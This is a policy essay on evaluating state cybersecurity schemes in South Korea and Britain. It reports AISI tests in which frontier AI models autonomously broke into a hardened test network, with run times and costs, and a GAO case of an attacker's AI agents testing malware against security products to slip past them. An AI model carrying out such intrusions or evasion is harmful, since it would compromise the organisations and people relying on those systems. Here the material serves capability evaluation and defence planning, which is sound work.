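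South Korea's planned AI security service would be a good opportunity for a randomized trial. If more than 10,000 firms apply, KISA could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the rates of serious breaches in the firms that were and weren't chosen. If the service cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%, a trial with about 430 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut the chance from 2% to 1%, each group would need about 2,300 firms. Both numbers are well within the size of the scheme.

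If too few firms apply, KISA could start helping half of them six months after the rest. It could also scan every applicant's systems from outside, which would show within weeks whether the firms with help had closed more of their exposed systems than the others. An outside scan does not measure breaches, but it is cheap and does not depend on owners reporting them.

A trial would delay help for some firms that need it. But the state cannot help every firm at once, and choosing firms by lottery is arguably fairer than helping whoever applies first. A trial would also cost much less than running the wrong scheme for five years.

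### AI attackers against a hardened network

AISI's tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know exactly which protections each network has. Zero Energy, the network in the December test, was a much harder target than the weakly defended networks tested in the spring. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it. The network's protections included dedicated computers for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic, a combination that few small firms have.

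The protections stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released all three models between July and November, so it is unsafe to assume that any fixed set of controls will be enough for years.

The set-up error let the models start inside the network, so the test did not fairly assess Cyber Essentials, whose controls mainly keep out attackers from the internet. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Most organisations use cloud logins and cloud security tools, which could have stopped the models or given them other ways in.

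The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers its results a minimum estimate of what the models can do. The models had no human guidance, and better tools or a larger budget might have improved their results.

Defenders may have time to stop an AI-driven attack. In a test reported in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A security team that noticed the intruder within five hours and disconnected the machine would have stopped even that run before it reached its goal. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable and that networks below the standard of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework are most at risk, but the test could not confirm this expert judgement.

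Defenders may soon have less time to respond. Help Net Security reports that the median run took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. Another reduction of the same proportion would bring the median below six hours, short enough for a run to start and finish overnight. A firm whose IT staff work only during the day would then need an automatic response or an outside service.

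In April AISI planned to build networks with active monitoring and with people or programs responding to attacks, but its December network still lacked these defences. According to Mathur, AISI will next test models starting from outside the network and from inside it. It would also help policymakers if AISI tested a typical small office network with and without the five Cyber Essentials controls. Comparing Zero Energy with AISI's earlier networks cannot show how much those controls matter, because the networks differ in too many other ways.

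### Testing with frontier models, and what the GAO found

Some evidence supports Lee's proposal for continuous testing. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several frontier models to search a test copy of their own research platform for mistakes in its set-up. They found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Security specialists had built and run the platform, so an ordinary company would probably have more of these mistakes. But AISI did not compare the results with those of a human tester given the same two weeks, and many companies lack staff who could fix the problems as quickly.

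The NCSC has a similar project, DROMOS, which uses frontier AI to search government code. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that the pilot found hundreds of potential flaws. We cannot tell how much safer the code became without knowing how many of the flaws were real and how many the departments fixed.

The bank breaches that Lee cited are weaker evidence for frontier-level testing. The attackers used widely available models, and running an ordinary scanner and acting on the results could have closed most of the gaps that regulators later identified. State testing would probably have helped, mainly because an outsider would have looked for the gaps. The case for testing with the strongest models will get stronger during 2027, when the NCSC expects open models to match the two Astra models.

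The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed research, interviewed specialists and held a meeting of experts over several days for its November 2026 report. Like the NCSC, GAO concluded that AI magnifies traditional attacks. It did not measure how well any defence works, and it found no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence. A small firm therefore has no reliable way to compare security companies that advertise protection against AI attacks. Several experts also named fragmented rules and insufficient data sharing as obstacles.

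GAO lists 16 policy options without ranking them. One is to improve how organisations apply basic practices. Others would restrict AI defences, for example by requiring a person to approve any action with serious consequences and keeping a rule-based backup in case the AI fails. Lim's platform would need such limits because it would adjust users' access in real time.

A case in the GAO report shows that some basic controls are easier to get around than others. In June 2026 investigators described an attacker whose AI agents tested malicious code against several security products to find ways past them. Malware protection, one of the five Cyber Essentials controls, is vulnerable to this kind of testing because the attacker can buy the same product. Closing an unnecessary internet connection is more reliable because it removes that route of attack.

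### Which measures help against which attacks

The value of each measure depends on how the attacker gets in.

| Attack | What helps most | What helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Passkeys, multi-factor login, alerts about unusual logins | Patches, flaw alerts, SBOMs |
| Known flaw with no patch installed | Automatic updates, a managed service, targeted alerts, going offline | A one-off consultation |
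| Flaw unknown to the maker | Fewer systems open to the internet, limited access, monitoring, safer software | Patching deadlines, alerts about published flaws |
| Compromised supplier | Limits on the supplier's access, duties on IT providers, a recovery plan | The customer's own certificate |

Stolen passwords are the best argument for putting basic controls first. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Essentials in 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 report by the American telecoms company Verizon, which found that attackers got in with stolen login details in 22% of the breaches it reviewed. Only 47% of British businesses use two-factor login, while 74% have a password policy. Two-factor login still protects an account after its password has leaked, which a rule requiring long passwords can't do, but a convincing fake website can trick a user into handing over a one-time code. Passkeys prevent this too, so the NCSC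 is right to prefer them.

For known flaws, patching speed matters most. In May 2025, almost a year before Mythos, the NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* already put the time between disclosure and exploitation at days. The 14-day patching limit in Cyber Essentials was therefore too long for urgent flaws even then. Targeted alerts are useful because a few flaws can do so much damage. Three flaws were behind 29 incidents, about 7% of the cases that the NCSC handled that year. A firm with one technician could have patched those three, even if it could not have installed every patch at once.

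A firm depends on its other protections when attackers exploit a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. On 1 December the NCSC's Peter Haigh advised organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they could not scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder might already be inside. Backups and a rehearsed plan shorten the disruption, but only 25% of British businesses have a formal incident response plan. Building safer software is the only measure that reduces the number of unknown flaws without finding each one first.

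A firm's own controls give it little protection if it has given a compromised supplier access to its systems. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the NCSC's previous annual review found that only 14% of British businesses had reviewed the cyber risks of their immediate suppliers in the past year. Even among medium and large businesses, only 28% had formally assessed any supplier. Requiring suppliers to hold a certificate is a reasonable start, but limiting which machines a supplier can reach works even when the supplier's own protection fails.

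The damage can also pass from customer to supplier. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the company about £196 million directly and the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Hinton mentions a haulage company that lost £390,000 in the first month. Even perfect security of its own would not have protected that company, which needed either a secure customer or enough cash to survive the stoppage. This supports Lee's view that governments should choose whom to protect based on the harm a break-in would do to others.

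### What nobody can measure yet

Published figures leave out most attacks. If 1% of the UK's 1.4 million businesses with employees suffer ransomware in a year, about 14,000 firms are affected. Even if each of the 1,831 reports to the NCSC came from a different one of those firms, the NCSC would have heard from only about one in eight. Some victims report to the police instead, and others say nothing because they fear losing customers.

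New reporting duties will improve the evidence but make comparisons with earlier years harder. Reported attacks could rise in 2027 even if the actual number fell. Governments will need a measure that does not depend on reporting, such as regular outside scans of the same random sample of firms.

Agencies publish figures on their activity more often than on its results. The NCSC reported that enrolment in Early Warning had risen by 52% and that it had matched and sent organisations more than 50 million events in a year. These figures indicate activity, but one infected computer can produce many events, and the total does not show how many organisations fixed the problem. Britain's service for repairing government domain records is a rare exception, because DSIT published how long repairs took before and after the service began.

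Most of the money has not yet had time to make a difference. The British discount on certificates opened in November, the Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, and KISA will not take applications for its AI service until February 2027. If firms join that service in the spring, a full year of results will not be ready before spring 2028. If the South Korean cabinet approves its budget proposal at the start of September again, it will have at most about half a year of results in September 2027, when it decides how much to spend on the service in 2028. KISA should therefore collect results from the first day.
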